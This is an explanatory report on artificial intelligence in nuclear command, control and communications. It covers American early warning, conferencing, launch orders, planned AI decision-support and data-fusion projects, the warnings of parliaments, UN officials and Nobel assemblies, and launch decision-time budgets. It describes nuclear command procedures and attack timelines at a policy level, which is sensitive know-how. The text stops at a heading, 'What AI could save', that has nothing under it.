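# Warnings about AI in nuclear weapons, planning and power plants: the case for caution

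## How nuclear forces are commanded and where AI is entering

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, advises its leaders and carries their orders to its nuclear forces. Americans usually call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI) would add software that learns from data and whose makers often cannot explain a particular output. Military commanders, parliaments, UN bodies and groups of scientists have warned that wider use of AI could cause errors, accidents and escalation. Several nuclear-armed governments are expanding its use anyway, and some of their officers think leaving AI out would be more dangerous.

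The question has become urgent partly because the old equipment is wearing out. Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, told a Senate subcommittee that the command systems the president relies on use "Cold War-era architecture". General Davis heads Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the American bombers and land-based missiles. Engineers are now replacing analogue parts of the network with digital ones, and must decide what kind of software the new parts will run.

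### Five functions and two demands

The fullest recent public description of the American system comes from Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists by a former Pentagon adviser on space policy. Hays takes the official list of functions from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy:

1. Detection, warning and attack characterisation: noticing a launch, and judging what it is, where it came from and what it threatens.
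2. Adaptive nuclear planning: preparing strike options and altering them as a crisis changes.
3. Presidential decision-making conferencing: connecting the president with advisers and commanders over secure lines.
4. Receipt and execution of presidential orders: getting a valid order to the crews, who then carry it out.
5. Management and direction of nuclear forces: knowing the condition of weapons and crews, and directing them before, during and after an attack.

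Two demands apply to all five. Weapons must always work when the president orders their use, which officials call positive control, and must never be usable without that order, which they call negative control. Nuclear surety is the programme of rules and tests meant to keep the weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

The two demands conflict. A lock that stops a rogue crew can also jam when a genuine order arrives. Letting a general act after the destruction of Washington makes retaliation more certain but also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. According to Hays, Cold War designers had to balance "fail-safe" mechanisms against "fail-deadly" ones, which would guarantee retaliation even after the loss of the national leadership. AI raises the same difficulty, because software that transmits orders faster serves the first demand but may weaken the second.

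### From a reported launch to an order

If an intercontinental missile lifted off in Russia, the first sign would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of American satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Once the engine burns out, little heat is left to detect, so the next evidence has to come from radar. Large early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota pick up the object as it climbs into view and measure its path.

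The American system looks for both kinds of evidence because of the two-sensor rule, which requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Specialists call it "dual phenomenology", though Hays notes that the term does not appear in unclassified government documents. A second kind of sensor can expose a false alarm from the first. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo, and a fault in a radar's computer produces no heat for a satellite to detect. After false warnings in 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon issued guidance that two sources working on different physical principles help to "ensure the highest possible assessment credibility". The guidance does not forbid acting on a single source, and Hays thinks that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president.

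Two US military commands share the work of missile warning, according to a Senate committee's 2025 questions to the admiral nominated to lead US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations (Correll, in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data. Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the warning and attack assessment as a whole.

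If the data look serious, officers convene a series of conferences by secure link. The first assesses the warning. In 1979, when a training tape produced a false picture of a Soviet attack, the process stopped at this stage. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference follows. If the president decides to strike, a last conference oversees the sending of the orders. The participants include the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Each conference follows a script so that the participants pass on the essential facts quickly and record their decisions. The whole process has to fit within the flight time of a missile, which is half an hour at most by Hays's figures.

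The president can choose from a library of prepared strikes, which planners at Strategic Command can adapt into something smaller or more specific as the crisis develops. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans, authentication codes and communication equipment. The president must also decide when to respond. The United States could launch on warning, which means firing back after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. It could also wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole attack and respond afterwards. American plans contain elements of all three options, and the government deliberately does not say which it favours.

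Only the president has the authority to order a nuclear strike. Correll, asked whether this should be so, answered only "yes". To give the order, the president reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit". These codes prove the president's identity but do not check whether the warning was right.

The command centre and Strategic Command then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. It goes out simultaneously by ultra-high-frequency radio, protected satellites, and aircraft trailing long wire antennas whose very-low-frequency signals reach submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and no one person knows enough to complete the procedure. Most American weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. A ballistic missile, unlike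 a bomber, cannot turn back after launch. If the ground centres fail, an officer aboard an airborne command post can direct the forces under classified procedures.

Nearly all the safeguards at the end of this chain test only whether the order is genuine. A missile crew cannot check whether the attack that prompted the order is real. That judgement depends on the sensors, software and officers at the start of the chain, so AI in early warning matters even though it is far removed from the launch itself.

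### Other nuclear powers

Much less is public about other countries. Britain carries all its warheads on submarines, and each new prime minister writes "letters of last resort" with instructions for the captains in case all communication with the government ceases. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines sail with similar instructions. In France, as in the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and for decades kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it had little use for an early-warning system. It has since been building warning satellites and radars.

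Russia's president also has a briefcase for communicating with the nuclear forces. In the 1980s the Soviet Union added a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to pass launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership. Perimeter's present condition is uncertain. It came from an older tradition of automation, though it often comes up in arguments about AI.

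### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

That tradition began with air defence. In the 1950s the American SAGE network (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) used large computers to process radar data, track aircraft and guide interceptors. Work began in 1957 on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which filtered cluttered radar returns automatically because operators could not do so unaided. By the 1970s, computers were separating missile plumes from background heat in data from warning satellites.

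Programs like these follow fixed rules. An engineer decides in advance that an object moving above a certain speed on a certain kind of path counts as a possible missile, and writes that rule in code. The rule may be bad, but another engineer can read the code, find the line that caused an error and change it.

In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing the rule. A training program takes many recorded tracks, some of missiles and some of other things, and adjusts thousands or billions of numbers in the model until it sorts the tracks well. The model may use patterns that no engineer would have thought to write down. It may also rely on a coincidence in the training data, and engineers can't find that mistake by reading the code.

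Language models, another application of machine learning, are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write documents. A tracking model returns a narrow answer, such as the probability that an object is a missile, whereas a language model can produce a summary, plan or argument on almost any subject. This range makes it useful to a planning staff but hard to test in full. One use already appears in missile defence, where Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes language-model assistants that point out possible timing conflicts in a new interceptor's flight software and suggest corrections. These assistants help engineers write the software and have no part in firing the interceptor.

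Officials use "AI" loosely for much of this range. Some of what they call AI is old technology, such as expert systems, which reproduce the reasoning of specialists in a narrow field, typically as written rules. Today's early warning systems also rely largely on older technology. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, calls them semi-automated, meaning that machines detect and track a possible launch and human operators interpret the results.

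### Current and planned uses

The most concrete new project comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In 2026 it invited companies to build the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of threats from space and missiles. The software must show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must attach a confidence score to its alerts and explain its conclusions. It must also have displays for human operators and direct connections to other machines that would "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Bids closed on 24 September 2026, so the software is at best an early prototype.

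Whether this counts as nuclear AI is debatable. The unit's description never mentions nuclear command. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) reported it for Defense News as a missile-defence project, against the background of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi treats it as part of the modernisation of nuclear early warning. There are grounds for that reading, since the sensors and networks overlap. Correll told the Senate that he wanted "non-traditional" sensors to feed the attack-warning system over the long term, and Hays says the Pentagon is rapidly deploying satellites that may contribute to nuclear command without having passed its certification. A picture assembled for missile defence could therefore reach the people who judge whether a nuclear attack is under way, even if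 nobody intended it for them.

This kind of fusion also affects the two-sensor rule, which works because an officer can see that a satellite and a radar have separately reported the same event. If software merges both feeds into a single alert with a score of, for example, 94 per cent, the officer cannot tell from the score whether both sensors reported the event or one did with high confidence. The Defense Innovation Unit does require a record of where the data came from, which would let an operator trace the alert back to the separate feeds if there were time. Hays also worries that automated acceleration may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication.

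There is also a serious argument for using AI to catch false alarms. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi lists two further possibilities: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and detecting unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, so software that caught them would help meet the demand that weapons never be used by mistake, provided it did not also discard real tracks.

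The main public evidence about AI in nuclear planning is what commanders have said. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several of their remarks. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that his command was developing decision-support tools, software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. A month later he said that if a president asked how to carry out some action, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted to know the state of his own forces more quickly, and said he did not want a machine like the one that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

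Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command told a symposium in 2025 that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would fire. He argued that signals in a future network will travel in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and that no human operator will be able to tell which path is safe. If he is right, the operator cannot check the software's choice of route either, only whether the message arrived intact. Hays rates any automatic rerouting that accidentally leaves out part of the decision chain as a medium risk. On Neuman's panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested a more modest use of AI, predicting failures and planning upgrades from past maintenance data.

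The table sets these uses beside others that have had less attention.

| Function | Use | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile tracking | Semi-automated detection and tracking, with human interpretation | Fielded | Agahi |
| Missile tracking | Machine learning to remove false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
| Missile tracking | Algorithms to pick out missile paths amid clutter | In development: Missile Defense Agency experiments | Hays |
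| Missile tracking | Matching of heat signatures; detection of faulty sensors | Proposed | Agahi |
| Data fusion | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | In development: bids closed September 2026 | Defense Innovation Unit |
| Data fusion | Project Maven, which analyses surveillance data | Fielded, for conventional operations | Hays |
| Planning | Decision-support tools at Strategic Command | In development in 2024 | TWZ |
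| Planning | Near-real-time modelling of an adversary's reactions | Proposed | Hays |
| Planning | Assessment of damage and surviving forces after a strike | Proposed | Hays |
| Communications | Choice of path for a nuclear order | Proposed | TWZ |
| Communications | Autonomous agents that defend military networks | In development, not specific to nuclear command | Hays |
| Maintenance | Prediction of failures in command systems | Proposed; similar tools fielded elsewhere in the military | TWZ |

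Every fielded system listed here is either the older kind of automation or a tool in conventional military use. According to Hays, as of January 2026 the United States had made no explicit policy decision to bring AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Most of the activity is in warning and planning, which shape what a president sees and which options are available.

### What "human in the loop" means

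Nearly every official who speaks in favour of these uses adds that a human will remain in the loop. In the strict sense, this means that a system cannot act until a person takes a required step. A human on the loop has less control, because the system acts by itself while the person watches and may step in. A fully automated process requires no human action or supervision. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that can support all three arrangements.

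Officials attach the phrase to different steps. At the 2025 symposium, Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara applied it to the final decision, which he said would always be the president's. Neuman applied it to communications, where the human's job would be to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". Cotton went furthest in a March 2025 statement to the Senate, quoted by Hays, in which he promised to keep a person in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

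A government could keep Gebara's promise and still give the president a warning that software had filtered, fused and scored, and a list of options that software had helped to draft. Cotton's wording, which includes "informing", would require a person to take part in those earlier steps too. Neither promise specifies how much that person must understand or how long they will have to disagree.

### What secrecy hides

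Outsiders learn about nuclear command and its use of AI from speeches, budget requests, calls for bids and company announcements, which reveal more about intentions than about equipment in service. The directives on certifying command systems are classified, as are the official details of alert levels and the procedures for handing over authority if leaders die. There is no public technical description of modern permissive action links, and Hays notes that older editions of the Pentagon's handbook gave more detail about how launch orders travel than the current one does. Companies that want to build the Defense Innovation Unit's system need staff with top-secret clearance, so its test results may never become public.

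The lack of a publicly confirmed machine-learning system in American nuclear command is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Even less is publicly known about Russia and China, so their rivals must plan for whatever systems they suspect exist.

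## Who has warned, and what they said

Because so little is public, it matters who is speaking. Serving commanders know the classified details, but they are asking legislators to pay for new equipment. Parliamentarians and UN officials can press for binding rules, though they see little of the systems those rules would cover. Scientists and retired officers can speak freely but work mostly from public information. Nearly all agree that a machine should never decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but they disagree about what AI should be allowed to do before that decision.

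### Parliament and the United Nations

The broadest proposed ban came from a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. The committee investigated AI in weapon systems during 2023 and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The inquiry was mainly about autonomous weapons, but one of the four proposals the committee highlighted in its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), is that Britain should lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

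The committee accepted that AI might make nuclear command more effective, but warned that it could also set off arms races or make a state more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, on purpose or by accident. With less time to decide, governments might misread one another. Someone could hack the software or tamper with its training data. Even if nobody attacked the system and the program worked correctly, users might mistake its "statistical correlations" for facts. For example, a model's report of a probable missile means that a track resembles the missile tracks in its training data, but an officer in a hurry may take it as confirmation that a missile is on its way.

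Read literally, the proposed ban would cover AI in every function of nuclear command, including software that removes false missile tracks or predicts when a radio will fail. The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, objected more narrowly in an interview with Army Technology, a trade news site. He accepted that intelligence gathered with AI may feed into political and military decisions, but warned against "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence". A ban on handing over decisions would still allow machine learning in early warning, which the proposed ban would prohibit.

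In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024), the Ministry of Defence said it was essential for the armed forces to adopt AI to keep their technological edge. It declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because others might treat one as the starting point for a treaty against such weapons, "at the worst possible time, given Russia's action in Ukraine". It also expected adversaries to use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. These arguments were about autonomous weapons, but they apply with at least as much force to nuclear command, because Britain could not easily check whether Russia or China was obeying a ban on software inside some of their most secret systems.

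A year later Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was under way on AI in British nuclear command. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, refused to discuss details. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reproduces his answer that Britain would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". He added that the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" were being researched. His promise protects the prime minister's sole authority to order a strike, but it would still allow AI in early warning, planning and communications, all of which the Lords committee had wanted to rule out.

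UN Secretary-General António Guterres has raised the subject more than once. In December 2024, according to Global Issues' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024), he singled out the possible integration of AI with nuclear weapons as particularly alarming and warned against leaving the fate of humanity to the "black box" of an algorithm. A black box is a model whose path from input to output nobody can read off or reliably explain.

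Guterres returned to the Security Council in September 2025 and said that decisions on nuclear weapons "must rest with humans – not machines", as Mishra (2025) reported in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. He also asked for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on lethal autonomous weapons that choose their own targets and operate without human control. He stated only a principle on nuclear command, which a government could endorse without changing any of its current plans.

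Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, described the debate that followed, in which Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said his country's conflict with India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. Asif was speaking for one of the two combatants, and his example involved no nuclear systems. But it suggests that AI can enter a crisis between nuclear powers through conventional weapons, whatever either side has promised about its nuclear forces.

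Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and others called for formal measures to control military AI. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". His objection was to the remedy, and it would probably extend to any UN-supervised treaty on nuclear AI.

### Nobel laureates and other scientists

A three-day meeting in Chicago in July 2025, 80 years after the first atomic bomb test, produced *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). About 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts took part. One paragraph of the declaration covers AI, and others cover nuclear testing, arms-control talks and missile defence. The signatories named "the fallibility of AI" as the risk but did not describe how it might fail. They asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen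 human control over nuclear command and to allow more time to judge whether incoming information is reliable and whether using force is wise.

They also acknowledged "the fallibility of human beings" and wanted at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. American launch crews already work this way, but the proposal would also end the president's sole authority to order a launch. The proposal addresses a weakness in the usual promise of human control, which is that one frightened or badly advised person can still make a catastrophic mistake. A second person would need time to hear the evidence and form a view, so the rule would be hard to follow unless governments also allowed the longer decision time that the signatories wanted.

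A larger assembly met from 14 to 16 July 2026 on Vatican land at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reported more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear researchers from over 30 institutions, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), or Rome Declaration, in which they warned that putting AI into nuclear systems leaves people very little time to use their own judgement in a crisis, or even replaces it with a machine's. They also expected AI to strengthen cyber attacks on strategic infrastructure and help spread falsehoods that would destroy the trust that talks between rivals depend on.

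Their demands on nuclear forces were these:

- No automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.
- States should adopt a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control.
- Nuclear-armed states must carry out fail-safe reviews, to make their forces less vulnerable to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.
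- States should prevent cyber operations against nuclear command.
- States should lower alert levels, lengthen decision time and move away from launch on warning.
- Governments should negotiate the verified elimination of all nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

The treaty's scope would depend on the meaning of "reckless", which the participants did not define. The Lords committee had wanted to prohibit AI in nuclear command altogether, but the Rome wording would permit any use that is not reckless. A government that added machine learning to its warning radars would surely say it had done so carefully. The looser wording may be easier for nuclear states to accept, and it could allow software that catches false alarms, but negotiators would still have to decide which uses to forbid.

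The phrase "meaningful human control" presents the same difficulty. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, an account of the meeting by Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that helped run it, lists the definition of the phrase among the recurring themes. Speakers also discussed escalation at "machine speed", where automated systems may react to one another faster than people can intervene.

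The demand to abandon launch on warning is easier to interpret. Abandoning it would give leaders more time whether or not their warning systems contained any AI, but military planners would have to accept that an enemy might destroy some of their missiles on the ground.

A government can conduct a fail-safe review without any agreement with a rival. It searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail or fall under someone else's control. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, it argues that the integration of AI is already under way and that the safety and security frameworks to manage it do not exist. A government could start at once, although a secret review will do little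 to reassure its rivals.

The Rome participants attached their proposals on command systems to much larger ones. They called for disarmament, asked governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI development possible, and opposed fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and halt it. A government that objects to disarmament or to limits on AI development has an excuse to ignore the narrower proposals. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration "a useful starting point" in a commentary that Clarke quotes. He wrote that its practical value would depend on governments turning the principles into rules and on developers making the relevant systems transparent.

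Slovic and Lin (2026) warned in October, in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that AI is a danger even if it never far exceeds human ability and nobody means any harm. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin works on cyber policy. They expect current systems to amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up spirals of escalation and swamp leaders with information during a crisis. The last of these fears conflicts with the military's case for AI, which starts from the claim that people already have more information than they can handle.

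### Governments and commanders

Governments have agreed most easily about the launch itself. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States agreed in Lima that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. France had joined Britain and the United States in promising human control in 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took the Xi-Biden agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. He shares the view that only human leaders should make such decisions. The terms he describes cover only the launch, so each country remains free to use AI in the warnings and advice that precede it.

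American commanders promise to keep humans in control of AI while campaigning for its wider use. In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also wanted AI to help protect the command network from intruders. He wrote that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

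Much of the commanders' case rests on the volume of data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports a speech in which Cotton cited an overwhelming flow of sensor data, growing threats and worries about cybersecurity. He said advanced systems "can inform us faster and more efficiently" and AI could give leaders more "decision space", the military's term for time and room to choose. He is right that human analysts cannot study every feed from a large sensor network. But software that condenses the data has to leave things out, and the person reading the summary may not know what is missing. Slovic and Lin fear a different failure, a flood of information, and a badly designed system could suffer from both.

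The commanders also point to the age of the equipment. Cotton told the senators that the country relied on "aging NC3 systems with a no-fail mission". The year before, his command had published three sets of requirements for the next generation, and it expected to publish six more in the 2025 financial year. The age of the equipment is a good reason to replace it, but not in itself a reason to use machine learning, because engineers could replace an obsolete computer with a modern one that still follows fixed rules.

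The age of the current systems does make the choice about AI more pressing, because they are rarely replaced. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, told his command's annual symposium in August 2026 that decisions on requirements, timelines and resources would serve the country for 50 to 70 years. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reported that he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks now under way, along with renewing the missiles, submarines and bombers. Engineers who design around machine learning today may therefore be making that choice for officers who will serve decades from now.

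Cotton told the Senate that China had passed 600 deliverable warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, and that North Korea's solid-fuel missiles could launch with much less warning than older types. In testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026), Correll said that AI, autonomous weapons and quantum technology were changing the character of war. He also said that China's space weapons focused on American nuclear command and control systems. These developments give commanders reason to fear an attack that arrives with less warning and damages the sensors meant to detect it. The testimony does not show how far China or Russia has brought AI into its own nuclear command.

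Correll made the competitive argument most strongly in another 2026 speech, to a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in Tampa. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes his view that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would gain "a profound, possibly existential advantage". He was referring to sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command across the armed forces, and he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use. He wanted AI to flag signs of change long before a human analyst could spot them. He also wanted leaders to have decision-support tools and wargaming systems that could model missions quickly.

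In the same speech, Correll warned that potential adversaries could use advanced AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*. The Lords committee had also warned of lost time, and concluded that governments should keep AI out of nuclear command. Correll sees the danger in the other side's systems, so for him it strengthens the case for adopting AI. A Chinese or Russian commander could apply the same reasoning to the American systems Correll was promoting.

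Correll's assurance about human control was looser than Cotton's. According to GovCIO Media, he said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the task was to develop it in a way that "preserves human judgment". Cotton had promised a human in the loop at every critical step that informs the president, which is a wider commitment. They may have differed only because one man was submitting written testimony and the other was addressing a conference, but the difference would matter a great deal if the looser wording became the standard for designing new systems.

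### Launching and informing in the press

Press reports often fail to distinguish AI that could launch weapons from AI that informs the people who might. UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* reports Lord Coaker's answer to Lord West. Coaker promised that humans would keep political control, but left open the use of AI elsewhere in the system. The article quotes him accurately, so an attentive reader can find the difference, but the minister never gave the assurance in the headline.

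Other headlines are more alarming than the plans they describe. TWZ wrote in a headline of AI helping to "control" the American arsenal, but the general quoted below it wanted software to choose the safest route for a message. Such software would carry a decision that a president had already made, though a lost or corrupted order could be disastrous. In June 2026 The New Republic introduced the subject in *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* with the out-of-control machine in *WarGames*, and wrote that "we’re hurtling toward that uncertain future".

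Coverage like this keeps attention on whether a machine should decide to launch, which people mostly agree about, rather than on early warning and planning. The table shows what each main speaker feared and proposed or promised.

| Speaker | Date | Risk named | Remedy or promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords committee | December 2023 | Arms races, escalation, hacking, misread outputs | International ban on AI in nuclear command |
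| Xi and Biden | November 2024 | AI replacing human judgement in a launch | Human judgement on launches |
| Guterres | December 2024 and September 2025 | AI joined to nuclear weapons; "black box" algorithms | Humans make nuclear decisions |
| Coaker | February 2025 | Unspecified risks in "sensitive applications" | Human political control; research into the risks |
| Cotton | March 2025 | Ageing systems, network intrusions, growing rival arsenals | AI to speed human decisions, with a human in the loop |
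| Chicago assembly | July 2025 | Fallible AI and fallible people | More human control, longer decision time, two-person rule |
| Correll | 2026 | Rivals' AI shortening decision time | Faster adoption that preserves human judgement |
| Rome assembly | July 2026 | Lost or replaced human judgement; cyber attack | Treaty against "reckless integration", fail-safe reviews, end of launch on warning |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | September 2026 | Integration without adequate safeguards | Fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country |

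## Time pressure and the minutes left for a decision

General Cotton hoped AI would give leaders more time to decide, while the Lords committee and the Rome assembly expected it to leave them with less. The dispute is mostly about a large missile attack already in the air. Shanahan points out that in other crises leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate.

### The time budget

A president who wants to fire back before the first warhead lands can deliberate only for the part of the missile's flight that nobody else needs:

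decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conferring + sending the order + launching)

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public figures. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer and a leading critic of quick launch. In his timetable for a Russian attack, a satellite detects the rocket plumes after one minute, and by minute 4 the warning teams must say how confident they are that the threat is real. Staff then spend up to five minutes reaching the president and any advisers they can find, and the head of Strategic Command takes another minute to explain the threat and the options. The president has until minute 17 to choose. The order goes out by minute 20, crews take two minutes to check it and prepare the missiles, and the launches follow over the next five. The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30.

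| Minutes | Land-based missile from Russia | Submarine missile fired from close range |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Conferring, including the briefing | 6 | 6 |
| Sending the order | 3 | 3 |
| Launching | 7 | 7 |
| **Left for the decision** | **7** | **−5** |

The submarine column keeps Blair's figures for each step and changes only the flight time. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile fired from near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, compared with about 30 for a land-based missile. The negative result means that even a president who decided instantly would be five minutes too late to launch all the missiles.

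Staff could hurry the steps before and after the president's decision. Knight-Boyle (2025) reports in *All the King's Weapons* that officers would probably bring the president in immediately during a massive surprise attack, and that the Pentagon could transmit the order within a minute of receiving it. If conferring took only the one minute needed for the briefing, and sending the order took another, the president would have two minutes to decide.

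Estimates for the land-based missile also vary. If the warheads took 30 minutes to arrive, Blair's figures would leave ten minutes for a decision, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who expect less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, after deducting the time needed to check whether the alarm is false. On Blair's timetable, radar confirmation arrives between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating, so waiting for all of it would leave two minutes, close to Lewis's estimate. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrived, which would defeat the purpose of the two-sensor rule.

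An attacker might shorten the flight further by firing a submarine missile along a flattened path, or depressed trajectory. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away in a time comparable to that needed to launch a land-based missile. They would need a manoeuvring warhead to destroy hardened targets. Ten years earlier, the CIA (1982) had seen no Soviet programme for such flights and thought the missiles would need extensive changes, so these very short times may be technically possible, but no one was known to be planning such an attack. Blair also expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast to escape detection altogether, which would leave no warning to assess, with or without AI.

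### How much of the deadline is policy

Physics determines a missile's flight time and when radar can first detect it above the horizon, but the president's deadline to respond before impact comes mainly from launch on warning. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017), the United States set its timetable during the Cold War so that it could launch its land-based missiles before attacking missiles landed. The silos cannot move, and any missiles still in them at impact may be lost.

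Officials have used the terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" loosely. The Cold War Joint Chiefs defined both as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead, but Hays uses "launch under attack" for a response that waits for the first detonations.

Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show how the policy of launching on warning developed. In the early 1960s radar gave about 15 minutes' warning. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told a senator in 1961 that this was long enough to assess an attack, confer, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But he apparently opposed doing so. A witness recalled him saying that the country would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough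 survived.

In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, considered "fire on warning" the best military response to one type of submarine attack. They judged it politically unacceptable, but expected the objections to weaken as warning systems improved and procedures became faster. Satellites introduced in the early 1970s extended the warning time to nearly 30 minutes, and by 1979 launch under attack was an option in the American war plan.

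Some insiders objected to launch on warning. William Odom, a White House military aide, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough and that American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Another critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but said "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". President Reagan's directive was a compromise under which the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

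The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* took a similar position. It says that the country keeps the capability but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy". According to the review, American forces can withstand a first attack, and the most plausible scenarios leave time for full deliberation. If so, a president could let the seven minutes pass and still retaliate. But the option remains in the plans, so crews and commanders must be ready to complete the whole sequence within half an hour.

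Changing the policy would not completely remove the deadline, because the president may be a target. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, points out that if the president died before acting, getting a usable order from a successor would be very difficult. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, the American-Canadian organisation that watches for air and missile attack.

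### What AI could save

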